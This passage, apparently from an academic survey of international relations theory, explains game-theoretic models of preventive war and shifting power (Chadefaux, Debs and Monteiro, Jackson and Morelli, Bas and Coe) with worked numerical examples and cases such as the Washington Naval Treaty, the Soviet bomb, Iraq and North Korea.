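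Suppose the rising state offers to leave capabilities as they are, which fixes its chance of winning a war at 30%, and to take 30% of the territory. The declining state gets 0.7 now and can count on at least 0.5 in the next period, together worth 1.15 after discounting, so it accepts. The rising state gets 0.75, about twice the 0.37 it could expect from war. It could also keep part of its rise, letting its chance go as high as 65%, if it handed over the entire territory in the first period.

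Chadefaux proves that when states can bargain over power itself, every equilibrium is peaceful, however large the coming shift, because freezing capabilities and dividing the territory in line with them always gives both sides more than war would. If war does occur, some obstacle must have kept the rising state from giving up its new strength.

Scrapping a ship, or never building it, reassures a declining state in a way that a rival's promise not to exploit its strength would not, because it changes each side's odds of winning a war. The declining state then no longer has to trust its rival's intentions.

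The theorem makes the strong assumption, though, that next period's power depends only on the shares the states agree on. This means that no state's power grows by itself and that a treaty can cover every part of a state's strength. Chadefaux (2009) reports in an earlier dissertation, *Negotiating Power*, that the result holds under uncertainty about growth rates and under any bargaining procedure in which war is an option. This extension does not cover cases where the two states have no way to offset the growth.

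### Ships, borders and steel

Chadefaux's main historical case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain came out of the First World War with the largest navy, but the United States had announced that it would build one "second to none" and Japan was expanding its own quickly. The treaty limited the fleets of all three, along with those of France and Italy, and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. A 1919 letter to President Wilson compared Anglo-American relations to those between Britain and Germany before the war. The letter is good evidence of alarm, but weaker evidence that Britain would have fought without the treaty, which the commitment problem would require.

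Demilitarized zones are a simpler case. They reduce first-strike advantages, since troops far from a border cannot easily launch a surprise attack. Chadefaux lists the zones between Israel and its neighbours after 1948, the Korean zone of 1953, and the withdrawal of Indian and Pakistani troops from their common border in 2002. None of these required either side to give up anything it valued for its own sake.

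The European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and others founded by treaty in 1951, regulated industries needed to make weapons. Its members put coal and steel under a common High Authority that could monitor them and impose fines. Chadefaux stresses that, unlike the Versailles treaty, this arrangement didn't hold back German growth but was meant to keep it from turning into a sudden military advantage over France. The community was also, he concedes, a trade arrangement that amounted to a cartel, so its founders' motives were mixed.

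Such treaties are rare, but this may be because most restraint leaves no record. A government that expects a new fleet to alarm its neighbours may never order it, so no crisis, negotiation or document follows. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Chadefaux calls this gap in the record a selection bias, because historians can count only a small part of the bargains that states have tacitly made.

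The argument is plausible, and it follows naturally from treating a build-up as a choice. It also makes the theory difficult to refute. Chadefaux reads the rarity of preemptive wars as possible support, reasoning that states defuse dangerous situations before they arise. But preemptive wars would be just as rare if first-strike advantages were seldom large enough to matter. States also sometimes show restraint for reasons unrelated to preventing a war. By Chadefaux's own account, Britain and Germany slowed their naval race between 1912 and 1914 because the spending had become pointless, and they were at war soon afterwards.

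### What states cannot trade away

A state can't give up its soldiers' experience, its doctrine or its technical knowledge the way it can scrap a battleship. Chadefaux answers that these matter mostly in combination with material capabilities, so a state can offset an advantage in skill by giving up more equipment. If power is the square root of know-how times equipment, a state whose know-how has quadrupled would have to cut its equipment to a quarter to leave its power unchanged. That is possible in theory, but few governments would agree to it, and it would do little good if the know-how let them replace the equipment quickly.

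Other capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, come only in large units. The rising state may then have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that the rival becomes the threat. A river causes the same problem in the territorial model.

A more general difficulty is that the sources of power are often also the sources of prosperity. A state can give up a shipbuilding programme, but if its economy keeps growing faster than its rival's, it can build a larger fleet later. In Chadefaux's example, China might be unwilling to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. If every concession of power is also a concession of wealth, the states are back in the game where the way they divide land also determines their odds of winning a war.

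That game stayed peaceful when power changed smoothly, but both states there valued the future equally. Chadefaux shows that war becomes possible if one state values the future less than the other. Suppose a declining state has a 60% chance of winning now, and its chance next period will be twice its share of the land minus one, so that with 70% of the land it would have a 40% chance. Each side loses 0.05 if they fight. If both have a discount factor of 0.95, the declining state needs at least 70% of the land this period to keep the peace, and the rising state will let it have up to 73%. If the rising state instead doesn't care about the next period at all, it will give up no more than 65%, which is less than the declining state needs, so they fight. An impatient rising state won't give up enough land now for a peace whose benefits come later.

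Differences in patience can lead to war when capabilities are tied to wealth, but not when states can trade capabilities separately, because they can then fix the future balance of power without distorting the present division of wealth. Chadefaux suggests that the most dangerous pair might be a declining autocracy, whose leaders can take a long view, and a rising democracy, whose leaders focus on the next election. But nobody can observe discount rates directly, so this remains a guess.

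Disarming toward one rival also weakens a state against the others. Suppose a state must satisfy a declining neighbour now and bargain with a third state later. If it makes the necessary concessions, the third state will have a 60% chance of beating it. If it fights the neighbour instead, it has a 70% chance of winning and becoming strong enough to cut the third state's chance to 20%, and a 30% chance of losing, which would raise that chance to 80%. Fighting therefore lowers the third state's chance to 38% on average, an improvement of 22 points. Chadefaux shows that the state fights if this improvement exceeds the combined cost of the war to both sides divided by the discount factor. With costs of 0.05 each and a discount factor of 0.95, the threshold is about 11 points, so the state fights. The model leaves out alliances, which might remove the problem or make it worse.

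Concessions can also endanger the leaders who make them. In 1930 an assassin attacked the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, after his government signed the follow-up to the Washington naval treaty. Much of the army and the right regarded the new agreement as treason. A rival may also doubt that the next government will keep to the schedule, particularly if that government could include officers who value the weapons for their own sake.

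This all assumes that a state which gives up capabilities will not regain them for a while. That is true in Chadefaux's model because the agreed shares hold until the next period. The assumption is reasonable for a navy, since building ships and training crews takes years and a rival would have time to respond. Troops can move back much faster. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister, Viviani, ordered French forces to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border, and General Joffre later had the order reversed. How much a state can reassure its rival by giving up a capability therefore depends on how long it would take to restore it and whether the rival would notice in time.

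## When a visible investment can be struck before it pays off

Building time matters when a state acquires a new capability as well as when it gives one up. A reactor or a missile takes years to finish, and until then the state has paid for strength it doesn't yet have. A rival that sees the work can attack before it is done. Debs and Monteiro built their 2014 model around this interval. The target chooses whether to invest, and the deterrer decides whether to attack before the new weapons are ready. Much of their article concerns investments that the deterrer may fail to detect, but in the simplest case the deterrer always sees what the target is doing.

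### The game

The game lasts two periods, and in each the states divide a good worth 1. At the start of the first period, the target decides whether to pay an amount *k* for a capability that will be ready in the second. The deterrer sees this decision and then either attacks, which destroys the programme, or offers the target a share of the good. The target can accept the offer or fight. In the second period the states bargain again, and the target can insist on more if it has the new capability. Unlike in Powell's model, a war settles the division for only one period, so its lasting effect is to leave the target as weak as before.

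Let *w*₀ be what the target gets by fighting for one period's good without the capability, and *w*₁ what it gets with it. Let *v*₀ be what the deterrer gets by fighting a target that lacks the capability. All three figures already allow for the damage that war does. Two quantities then decide the outcome, along with *k*. The effect of militarization is the target's discounted gain in bargaining strength,

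E = δ(*w*₁ − *w*₀),

and the cost of preventive war is the part of one period's good that the fighting destroys,

C = 1 − *w*₀ − *v*₀.

Suppose fighting is worth 0.1 to the target now and 0.6 once it has the capability, and 0.7 to the deterrer now. The discount factor is 0.9 and the capability costs 0.1. Then E is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and C is 0.2. Because the deterrer makes the offers, it never gives the target more than the target could get by fighting. The payoffs over the two periods are:

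| What happens | Target gets | Deterrer gets |
|---|---|---|
| The target does not invest | 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 | 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 |
| The target invests and the deterrer allows it | −0.1 + 0.1 + 0.54 = 0.54 | 0.9 + 0.36 = 1.26 |
| The target invests and the deterrer attacks | −0.1 + 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.09 | 0.7 + 0.81 = 1.51 |

A deterrer that sees an investment is better off by 0.25 (E minus C) if it attacks, so its threat is credible. The target can work this out, compares 0.09 with 0.19, and does not invest. The deterrer then has no reason to attack, because war against a target that isn't investing would leave it 0.2 worse off.

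Suppose the deterrer's payoff from war falls to 0.4, perhaps because the target could damage its cities or because the fighting would be far from home. C rises to 0.5. Attacking is worth 0.4 + 0.81 = 1.21 to the deterrer, slightly less than the 1.26 it gets by allowing the investment, so its threat to attack is not credible. The target invests and gets 0.6 of the good in the second period instead of 0.1. There is still no war, because the deterrer would rather concede than fight. But the two states together get only 1.80 instead of 1.90, because the target has spent 0.1 on weapons that only improved its bargaining position.

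A capability may also cost more than it is worth. If *k* were 0.5, more than E, the target would end up with 0.14 even if nobody interfered, so it would not invest regardless of the deterrer's threats. The target therefore invests only if E is greater than *k* but no greater than C. Debs and Monteiro prove that peace holds in all of these cases when the deterrer always sees the investment.

### Why a larger shift is safer

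In the standard models, a rise in power that is large compared with the cost of war causes a war. Debs and Monteiro's deterrer makes much the same comparison between E and C. If the target had no choice and the capability arrived by itself, the deterrer would attack, because attacking would bring it 1.51 and waiting only 1.26. Even if it could take the whole good in the first period, waiting would bring it only 1.36. With the same numbers, the result is peace when the target can choose not to invest.

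This reverses the usual relation between the size of a shift and the danger of war, because a larger prospective shift makes the deterrer's threat more believable and the target less likely to invest. With C at 0.2, the deterrer will attack to stop any capability that would raise the target's war payoff above about 0.32. A smaller programme that raised it to 0.3 would have an effect of 0.18, which is below C, so the deterrer would tolerate it and the target would gain 0.08 after paying for it. Small shifts, and shifts that would have been very costly to prevent, should therefore occur, while large preventable ones should never start.

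In Chadefaux's model, a rising state agrees to stay weak and gets a share of the territory in return. The target in Debs and Monteiro's model also stays weak, by not investing, but it has no treaty and gets nothing in return. Its payoff of 0.19 is exactly what it would get by fighting in both periods. The target therefore has a strong reason to look for a way around the threat of a strike, even though the peace may look stable from outside.

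### The assumptions that carry the result

The most important assumption is the delay between paying for a capability and having it. The political scientist David Lake, replying to Debs and Monteiro at Duck of Minerva, called this lag the key innovation of their model. If the weapons in the example worked as soon as the target paid for them, an attack would come too late to stop the target from getting them. The target could demand 0.6 in both periods and end up with 1.04, and the deterrer would do better to concede than to fight an opponent that was already strong.

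Only one state invests, so the deterrer cannot respond to the target's programme with its own. If the deterrer could invest too, it might offset part of the shift and have less reason to attack, or it might start an arms race. The target also has just one programme. If it could arm in several small steps, it might pass the threshold without any single step being worth a war, much as Fearon's proposer takes territory in small pieces. But a deterrer that foresaw the whole series would consider the steps' combined effect, as the declining state does in Krainin's account of slow rises.

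The threat of attack also deters investment only if the investment costs more than it brings in before the deterrer can attack. The deterrer's offers already hold the target down to what it could get by fighting, so if attacked, the target loses only the 0.1 it invested. If the programme earned 0.15 in the meantime, the target would get 0.24 by investing and fighting, compared with 0.19 by refraining, so it would invest and there would be a war.

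Finally, the threat of attack deters investment only if the attack is likely enough to succeed. Suppose it destroyed the programme only seven times in ten. Attacking would then be worth 0.7 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 1.375 to the deterrer, so it would still attack. But the target would get 0.225 by investing, more than the 0.19 from holding back, because three times in ten it would keep its new capability. The states would therefore fight even though both see everything. In this example, an attack is worth launching if it has more than a 44% chance of success, but the prospect deters the target only if the chance is at least 78%. Between those values, the target invests and the deterrer attacks.

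A successful attack may only delay the target's investment. Debs and Monteiro also analyse a game without a final period, in which a preventive war stops the target from investing for a fixed number of periods, after which it can try again. Much more is at stake than in the two-period game, because the new capability would last forever while the deterrer bears the cost of war once. In the two-period game, the deterrer got only 0.4 from war and would not fight. In this version, the same deterrer would get 4.5 by allowing the investment and 8.5 by attacking if the target never tried again.

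Whether the threat is believable then depends on what the deterrer expects to happen after an attack. Suppose the target can invest again in the next period, and the deterrer expects it to do so and expects to give in then. Attacking now is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.45, slightly less than giving in at once, so the deterrer gives in and the target does better to invest. If both sides instead expect the deterrer to attack every attempt, it will attack, and the target does better not to invest. Both sets of expectations are self-fulfilling. But if an attack stops the target from restarting for even one period, attacking is worth about 4.86, and the deterrer attacks even if it expects to give in to the next attempt.

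In the longer game, a deterrer that is unwilling to fight may be able to keep the target from arming by offering it a larger share of the good. Suppose the capability would raise the target's war payoff only from 0.1 to 0.15, with the other numbers unchanged and the deterrer's war payoff at 0.4. The deterrer would not fight over so small a shift, even in the long run. The target gains by investing, but would refrain if it received at least 0.135 of the good in every period instead of 0.1. The deterrer does better by giving the target 0.135 than by letting it arm.

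The deterrer might break such a deal, though. If it stopped paying, the target would need one period to invest and another before it could use the result. That delay, which also gives the deterrer time to attack, would let it keep the old terms for two periods. When the deterrer always sees the investment, the deal holds only if *k* is at least as large as E. If the capability in the example cost 0.02 instead of 0.1, the target would need 0.143 per period, and the deterrer would do better to stop paying. A target is therefore easier to buy off when the capability is expensive, even if the deterrer is certain to see any investment.

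### Where large, rapid shifts come from

The argument applies to fewer cases if most large shifts in power happen on their own, but Debs and Monteiro hold that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment. Researchers can check this with the standard index of national power from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars and states since 1816. Because the index is built from each state's total and urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, military spending and number of soldiers, researchers can count sudden shifts in economic and military strength separately.

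But a count of one-year shifts is bound to find more of them in armies than in economies, because a government can double its military budget in a year but not its population. An economy that gains two points a year on its rival for twenty years would never appear in the count, and Krainin showed that such a rise can cause a war between patient states.

The index also measures inputs rather than fighting strength, and its inputs suit an older kind of war. It leaves out nuclear warheads, the quality of equipment and knowledge that a state could turn into weapons. A first nuclear weapon may change what a state can demand far more than a 10% increase in soldiers would, but the index would reflect only the money spent on it. Conversely, a jump in spending may add little fighting strength. Armies also shrink quickly after major wars, so some sudden shifts may come from states disarming at different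 speeds. Finally, a 10% change in the index is not a ten-point change in the chance of winning, so a count of such changes cannot show how often E would have exceeded C.

A more awkward problem is that the index records only what states built, so it misses programmes that a deterrer's threat prevented, just as it misses the tacit restraint that Chadefaux describes. If the model is right, the military shifts that appear between states at peace are mostly ones that a rival judged too small or too costly to stop. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* tries to get closer to leaders' thinking with an empirical model of states' future power. This can capture expected growth, but it has trouble with programmes that a government considered and dropped for fear of attack.

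### When arms take effect at once

In other models of chosen power, arms take effect immediately. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli 2009) has two states arm at the same time. Each then sees exactly what arms the other has and decides whether to attack. If neither attacks, they choose their arms again in the next period. A war ends the game, and the winner takes some of the loser's future income. In the basic version, the states can't bargain, so the only alternative to war is to leave each other alone.

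The outcome depends on how costly war is. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, each side's odds are proportional to its arms, the discount factor is one half, and the winner gains half of the loser's future income while the loser keeps nothing. If a war costs each side less than an eighth of one period's income, they fight at once, because otherwise each would have to spend three eighths of its income on arms in every period. If a war costs more than half of one period's income, attacking even a defenceless neighbour isn't worthwhile, and there is an equilibrium in which neither state arms. In between, war breaks out with some probability in every period, however long the peace has lasted.

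Full visibility doesn't secure peace in this middle range because both states choose their arms before either sees what the other has chosen. Suppose both were heavily armed and sure not to fight. Either could save money by having slightly fewer weapons, and the other would see this and still not find war worthwhile. But if both cut back, either could arm heavily and overwhelm the other. No fixed level of arms is stable, so the states have to choose their arms unpredictably.

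Jackson and Morelli show that three levels of armament must then appear. Doves arm lightly and are sometimes attacked by hawks, which arm heavily. Deterrents fall in between, with just enough weapons to keep hawks from attacking, though this level would be a poor choice against a weakly armed opponent. A bigger advantage for hawks over doves makes war less frequent, since more states choose the level that deters. The randomness can describe governments choosing at random, or a world in which different countries settle on different levels of arms and none knows which level it will face.

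Jackson and Morelli compare their model with Powell's 1993 model, in which states take turns arming. Each state knows that its rival will see its weapons and can respond before the state can change them again, and the result is a lasting stalemate without war. Jackson and Morelli conclude that war becomes inevitable if part of a state's arms is not yet fixed when its rival responds. Like Debs and Monteiro's result, this suggests that the order of moves matters, because seeing a rival's weapons helps to keep the peace if there is time to respond before they matter.

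The models also differ in whether the states can settle. Debs and Monteiro's states can always divide the good to avoid a fight, but those in Jackson and Morelli's basic model cannot. If they could sign binding agreements after arming, they would never go to war, so the missing delay is not the only reason for war in that model.

In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) let states bargain, but neither is sure of the other's strength. Most models of private information assume that states start out knowing different things. Here they begin with no secrets and create the uncertainty themselves when they invest in military capacity before a crisis. Each has reason to keep the other guessing about how much it invested, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori connect this to the large sums that governments spend on military secrecy and to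 how often they disagree about the balance of power.

A later model by Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, gives a simple version of the logic. Two states dispute a good worth 1, war reduces its value to 0.8, and a strong state beats a weak one 90% of the time. Becoming strong costs 0.1, and neither state can see whether the other has armed. If both were sure to arm and then split the good equally, each would get 0.4, but either could secretly skip the weapons and get 0.5. If neither armed, each would get 0.5, but either could secretly arm and fight for 0.72, or 0.62 after the cost of arming. Hidden arms therefore can't keep the peace, because a state that is sure of peace will stop paying for them.

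| Model | When new arms take effect | What a state knows when it decides whether to fight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debs and Monteiro, visible investment | One period after the target pays | Whether the target is investing | Peace, with or without a power shift |
| Jackson and Morelli | Immediately | Both sides' arms | War with some probability, unless its cost is very high or very low |
| Meirowitz and Sartori | Before the crisis begins | Its own arms, with a guess at the other's | A risk of war that the states create by staying secretive |

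If arms take effect at once, making a crisis easier to settle can also encourage states to arm. Jackson and Morelli add a chance that two states can sign a binding settlement after arming. As that chance grows, wars become rarer overall, but there are more hawks and fewer deterrents, and a crisis without a settlement is more likely to end in war. In the version with three levels of arms, the states are on average no better off, because the added cost of arming cancels what they save on war. Jackson and Morelli report that this pattern matches data from 1816 to 2000, though other changes over that period could have produced the same trends.

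Meirowitz and colleagues find a stronger effect when the arming is secret. Direct peace talks reduce the chance of war between states whose strength is already settled, but they also make it less dangerous to arm. If arming is neither too cheap nor too expensive, enough additional states arm that war becomes more frequent overall. A mediator can avoid this problem by hearing each side in private and sometimes not telling a strong state that its opponent is weak. The strong state then accepts less than it would otherwise demand, so states have less to gain by arming.

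## When the investment can be hidden

A credible threat to attack keeps the target from investing only if the deterrer would notice the investment. Governments have missed real weapons programmes and have also suspected programmes that did not exist. Debs and Monteiro therefore study a deterrer that may not see whether the target has invested. This uncertainty makes war possible, even against a target that never invested.

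### How good detection has to be

The game is the same as before, except that the deterrer detects an investment only with probability *s*, the signal quality. The model allows no false alarms, so a deterrer with evidence of an investment can be certain that the target invested. If the deterrer has no evidence, the target may not have invested, or its investment may have gone undetected.

With the earlier numbers, the effect of militarization E is 0.45, the cost of preventive war C is 0.2 and the capability costs *k* = 0.1. Suppose the deterrer attacks only when it has evidence. A target that invests pays 0.1 for certain and gains 0.45 if the deterrer misses the programme, which happens with probability 1 − *s*. It holds back if

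(1 − *s*)E ≤ *k*.

This requires a signal quality of at least 1 − 0.1/0.45, or about 0.78. The deterrer can therefore keep the peace even though it would miss more than a fifth of secret programmes. If the capability cost 0.02, the deterrer would have to detect about 96% of them, so cheap capabilities require much better detection.

If signal quality falls to 0.5, an investment costs 0.1 and brings an expected 0.225, so the target wants to invest. But a deterrer that expects this will attack without evidence. A target that is sure to be attacked would rather save its 0.1, and the deterrer then has no reason to attack. No fixed choice by either state is stable, so in equilibrium the target invests with some probability and the deterrer sometimes attacks after seeing no evidence of investment. These probabilities can also represent each side's uncertainty about what the other has decided, without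 either government choosing at random.

The target's probability of investing, *q*, has to leave the deterrer undecided. After seeing nothing, the deterrer loses C if it attacks. If it waits, it loses E in the event that a hidden programme exists. It is indifferent when it puts the chance of a hidden programme at C/E, or 44%. If the target invests with probability *q*, the chance that it has done so and escaped detection is *q*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *qs*). Setting this equal to C/E gives

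*q* = 1/[*s* + (1 − *s*)E/C].

At a signal quality of 0.5, *q* is 0.62. If the deterrer sees no sign of investment, its suspicion that the other side has invested falls from 62% to 44%, which is not enough to make it prefer peace.

The deterrer's behaviour in turn has to leave the target undecided. Let *r* be the probability that the deterrer leaves the target alone after seeing nothing. An investment succeeds only if the deterrer both misses it and does not attack anyway, so the target is indifferent when (1 − *s*)*r*E = *k*, or

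*r* = *k*/[(1 − *s*)E].

This is also 0.44 in the example, by coincidence, so the deterrer attacks 56% of the time when it has seen nothing.

In a hundred such disputes, the target would invest in about 62. The deterrer would detect the investment and attack in 31 of these, and would attack in another 17 without having detected it. The remaining 14 investments would succeed. The deterrer would also attack 21 of the 38 targets that did not invest. Of the 69 wars in all, these 21, or 31%, would be mistaken preventive wars.

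| Signal quality | Target invests | Deterrer attacks after seeing nothing | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 78% | 78% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 69% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 73% | 26% | 64% | 11% |
| 0.77 | 78% | 3% | 61% | 1% |
| 0.78 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |

Debs and Monteiro prove that better detection makes war less likely and reduces the share of wars that are mistaken. In the example, the chance of war changes little until detection reaches the threshold, where it drops from 61% to zero. The target even invests more often as detection improves, because finding no sign of investment is more reassuring when the deterrer has good intelligence. The target can therefore invest more often before the deterrer becomes suspicious enough to attack. A modest improvement in intelligence may mostly change which targets the deterrer attacks, without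 preventing many wars.

The target gains nothing from being able to hide its investment. Its expected payoff is still 0.19, the same as if it never invested. The deterrer gets 1.51 instead of 1.71, the same as if it attacked every time. Together they lose 0.2, about 0.14 from war damage and 0.06 from spending on weapons.

### How the stakes affect the risk

A larger prospective shift is safer when the deterrer always sees the investment, but dangerous again when the target can hide it. At a signal quality of 0.5, raising the size of the shift, E, from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the chance of war from 60% to 75% and the share of mistaken wars from 11% to 44%. A larger shift makes secret investment more tempting and lowers the level of suspicion needed to justify an attack.

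Debs and Monteiro summarise their theory by saying that war becomes more likely as its cost falls relative to the shift it would prevent. This is true when the cost drops from above E, where war is impossible, to below it. Once the cost is below E, however, reducing it further with everything else fixed makes war less likely in the formulas. At a signal quality of 0.5, cutting the cost from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the chance of war from 76% to 64%. A target invests less often when the deterrer can fight at low cost, so the deterrer has fewer real programmes to attack. But the share of wars that are mistaken, meaning the target had not invested, rises from 4% to 56%.

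### Buying peace when strikes wear off

In the longer version of the game, a preventive war disarms the target for only *N* periods, a number that Debs and Monteiro call its effectiveness. Because the target pays for the capability once and then keeps it, the condition for deterring it without concessions becomes

(1 − *s*)E ≤ (1 − δ)*k*.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the deterrer now has to detect almost 98% of programmes instead of 78%.

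If detection falls short of that, the deterrer can try to buy the target off. Suppose signal quality is 0.9. The target will refrain from investing if it gets about 0.035 more of the good in every period than the 0.1 it could get by fighting. The deterrer has to compare this payment with what would happen if it stopped paying. The two states would go back to secret investment and attacks on suspicion, which costs the deterrer as much as fighting a war every time the target became able to invest again. Peace can be bought if the concession is no larger than the cost of war averaged over the periods between wars. In full, the condition is

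[(1 − *s*)E − (1 − δ)*k*]/[*s* + (1 − *s*)δ] ≤ δ(1 − δ)C/(1 − δ^(*N*+1)).

The left side is the concession that the target requires. The right side is the averaged cost of war, discounted by one period because the deterrer keeps its concession now and fights later. If a strike disarms the target for five periods, the deterrer will concede up to 0.0384 per period to avoid war, and the target needs 0.0354, so a deal is possible. If it disarms the target for six, the deterrer will concede only 0.0345, and the deal fails. Better weapons for attacking a programme can therefore prevent a peaceful deal, because a deterrer that can disarm the target for longer has less reason to make concessions.

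Greater patience does not ensure a deal. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the other numbers unchanged, the two states can reach a deal only if a strike disarms the target for three periods or fewer. A more patient target gives more weight to having the capability forever than to the one-time cost of the investment, so it asks for more. A more patient deterrer also puts more value on the later periods in which a strike would keep the target weak. Debs and Monteiro show that a deal may remain impossible however patient both states become.

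Debs and Monteiro also find that, where war remains possible, more effective strikes make it less likely but more often mistaken. If a strike delays the target for longer, the deterrer will attack on a weaker suspicion, so the target invests less often. In the example, disarming the target for twenty periods instead of six lowers the chance of war each time the target can invest only from 79.5% to 78.8%, but raises the share of mistaken wars from 90% to 94%. Wars are also further apart, because the target has to wait longer before it can try again. These percentages are so high partly because a permanent capability is worth so much more than the losses from a single war that the deterrer will attack on very little suspicion. They are hard to believe as a description of real wars, but they do not depend on anyone misjudging the evidence.

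### Programmes that a rival knows about

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the target can hide whether it has a programme, and a single investment completes the programme. Often, though, a rival knows that a programme exists but not how close it is to success. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models this kind of secrecy by letting a new military technology reach each state by chance, with a probability that may grow over time.

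Bas and Coe treat the technology's arrival as exogenous and give two conditions under which this is reasonable. The technology must be worth more to a state than it costs, and the states must be unable to monitor each other well enough to enforce an arms control agreement. A state that could choose whether to pursue the technology would then always do so, and modeling the choice would add little.

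In Bas and Coe's model, war is more likely if the expected shift in power is large, probable and durable. War can also start before either state has the new technology, if one is more likely to get it first or if both expect a war once one of them has it. In Fearon's model, the declining state fears an unfavourable peace, because power only moves toward its rival. Where new technology might favour either side, a state can also rationally fight now because it fears a later war. Bas and Coe apply this to the Musket Wars among the Maori of New Zealand in the early nineteenth century, in which tribes with firearms from European traders attacked tribes without them. They argue that the armed tribes were partly trying to keep their neighbours from getting muskets too.

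*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) develops a second model, for nuclear weapons, in which the investment is again a choice. Without a deal, the state always invests when it can, so its rival must decide when to attack. Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of winning a war now but would have only a 30% chance once the state had the bomb. War costs each side 0.1 of the good in every later period, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the simplest version, the rival gets no useful news about the programme's progress, and it attacks at once only if the programme has more than an 11% chance of success per period. At 5%, the rival does better to wait and keep its advantage, although the state will almost certainly get the bomb eventually.

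Bas and Coe give a similar account of the Soviet bomb. In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, President Truman wrote a private note about building up a stock of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. His government knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb but did not attack, and the Soviet Union tested one three years later. Bas and Coe argue that Washington held back partly because it expected the programme to take much longer. Other accounts stress that the United States was unprepared for another war or had moral objections to starting one. The case supports Bas and Coe's focus on progress, since Washington already knew the programme existed. It is weaker evidence of what Truman would have done with an accurate forecast, because he wrote the note in private and in anger, not as a plan for war.

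The Soviet case also fits awkwardly with the game in which the target either invests or does not. Washington was sure that Moscow was investing, so an American threat should have either stopped the programme or led to war. Debs and Monteiro can explain the peace if a war would have cost the United States more than it expected to lose from a Soviet bomb. But then American leaders would have had no reason to attack even if the Soviets had been close to success, whereas in Bas and Coe's model a forecast that the bomb was closer could have changed their decision.

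In the full 2016 model, the programme has to pass through two stages, and the rival sometimes learns which one it has reached. With every period that brings no news, the rival thinks it more likely that the programme is in the second stage. Suppose that in each period a first-stage programme has a 20% chance of completing that stage, and a second-stage programme has a 10% chance of producing a bomb. Under the formula in the online appendix, the rival puts the chance that the programme is in its second stage at 18% after one period without news, 59% after five and 80% after ten. Firm news that the programme is still in its first stage returns this estimate to zero. Without such news, the estimate may eventually rise high enough for the rival to attack.

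A lack of evidence therefore has opposite effects in the two theories. In Debs and Monteiro's game, a deterrer that sees no sign of a programme becomes less suspicious, because a programme might have left some trace. In Bas and Coe's model, the rival already knows that the state is investing, so when it sees no sign of progress, it has to consider that the work may be further along than it thought. The state can then get the bomb by surprise, suspected progress can cause a crisis, or the rival can go to war over a programme that was still far from success.

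According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, the 2016 model implies that better intelligence, sabotage or a stronger ability to strike may discourage one state from seeking nuclear weapons while encouraging another. A government therefore has to judge each measure by its effect on each possible proliferator. In another paper, Bas and Coe find that rivals usually agree on a deal to end a programme either when it is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, and a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and continue its programme.

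### Iraq and North Korea

Debs and Monteiro designed their theory with the 2003 invasion of Iraq in mind. In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), they argue that the American government invaded mainly to stop a suspected nuclear programme. A nuclear Iraq would no longer have been vulnerable to American attack, so the expected shift in power was large. The easy victory of 1991 also made another war look cheap. Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programme to build them, which makes the invasion the standard example of a mistaken preventive war.

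They attribute the timing to the attacks of 11 September 2001. American leaders lost confidence that their intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time and began to worry that Iraq might give a weapon to terrorists. In the model, signal quality fell and E rose, and both changes make war more likely. Saddam Hussein let United Nations inspectors return in late 2002, but the results were ambiguous, and Washington wanted proof that there was no programme.

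North Korea had a nuclear programme and later built weapons, but the United States did not attack it. Debs and Monteiro attribute the difference from Iraq to the cost of war. North Korea could have done enormous damage to South Korea with conventional artillery. Nuclear weapons would also have changed less, since the United States already had few good military options against North Korea. If the cost of war (C) is larger than the effect of the weapons (E), the deterrer does not attack, however certain it is of the programme. This comparison is the theory's best evidence, because the United States did not attack the country that was building the weapon.

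David Lake had already used Iraq to criticise bargaining theory. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), he argues that both governments formed self-deluding beliefs and that the theory ignores the costs of governing a defeated country. He concludes that the study of war needs a new behavioural theory that starts from how leaders actually form beliefs. In his 2013 reply to Debs and Monteiro, he argues that their model does not fit the case because it relies on uncertainty, and nearly everyone in the Bush administration was convinced, wrongly, that Iraq was developing these weapons.

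Debs and Monteiro answer that American officials were unsure whether Iraq had a programme and whether they would detect a later attempt in time. In the example, a 44% suspicion is enough to justify an attack, and a lower one is enough if the shift is larger relative to the cost. Debs and Monteiro also refer to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Cheney, which treated unlikely but catastrophic threats as certain. In their model, a 1% suspicion would justify war only if E were a hundred times C. They do describe the expected cost of fighting Iraq as orders of magnitude smaller than that of deterring a nuclear-armed Saddam.

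This leaves part of Lake's objection unanswered. The model's mistaken wars happen when the deterrer has seen nothing and cannot rule out a hidden programme. The model has no false alarms, so it cannot produce a war in which a government believes false evidence. If American leaders attacked because they trusted bad intelligence, the model leaves out the cause of the war, even though the outcome looks the same.

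Lake also asks why Saddam did not prove his innocence when war was almost certain. He thinks Saddam wanted both Iran and the Shiite majority in Iraq to believe that he might have the weapons. Debs and Monteiro accept that this may have mattered but say that the war can be explained without it. Saddam had addressed several audiences for more than a decade without being invaded. He also hoped that Russia or France would stop the Americans, or that casualties would turn American opinion against the war.

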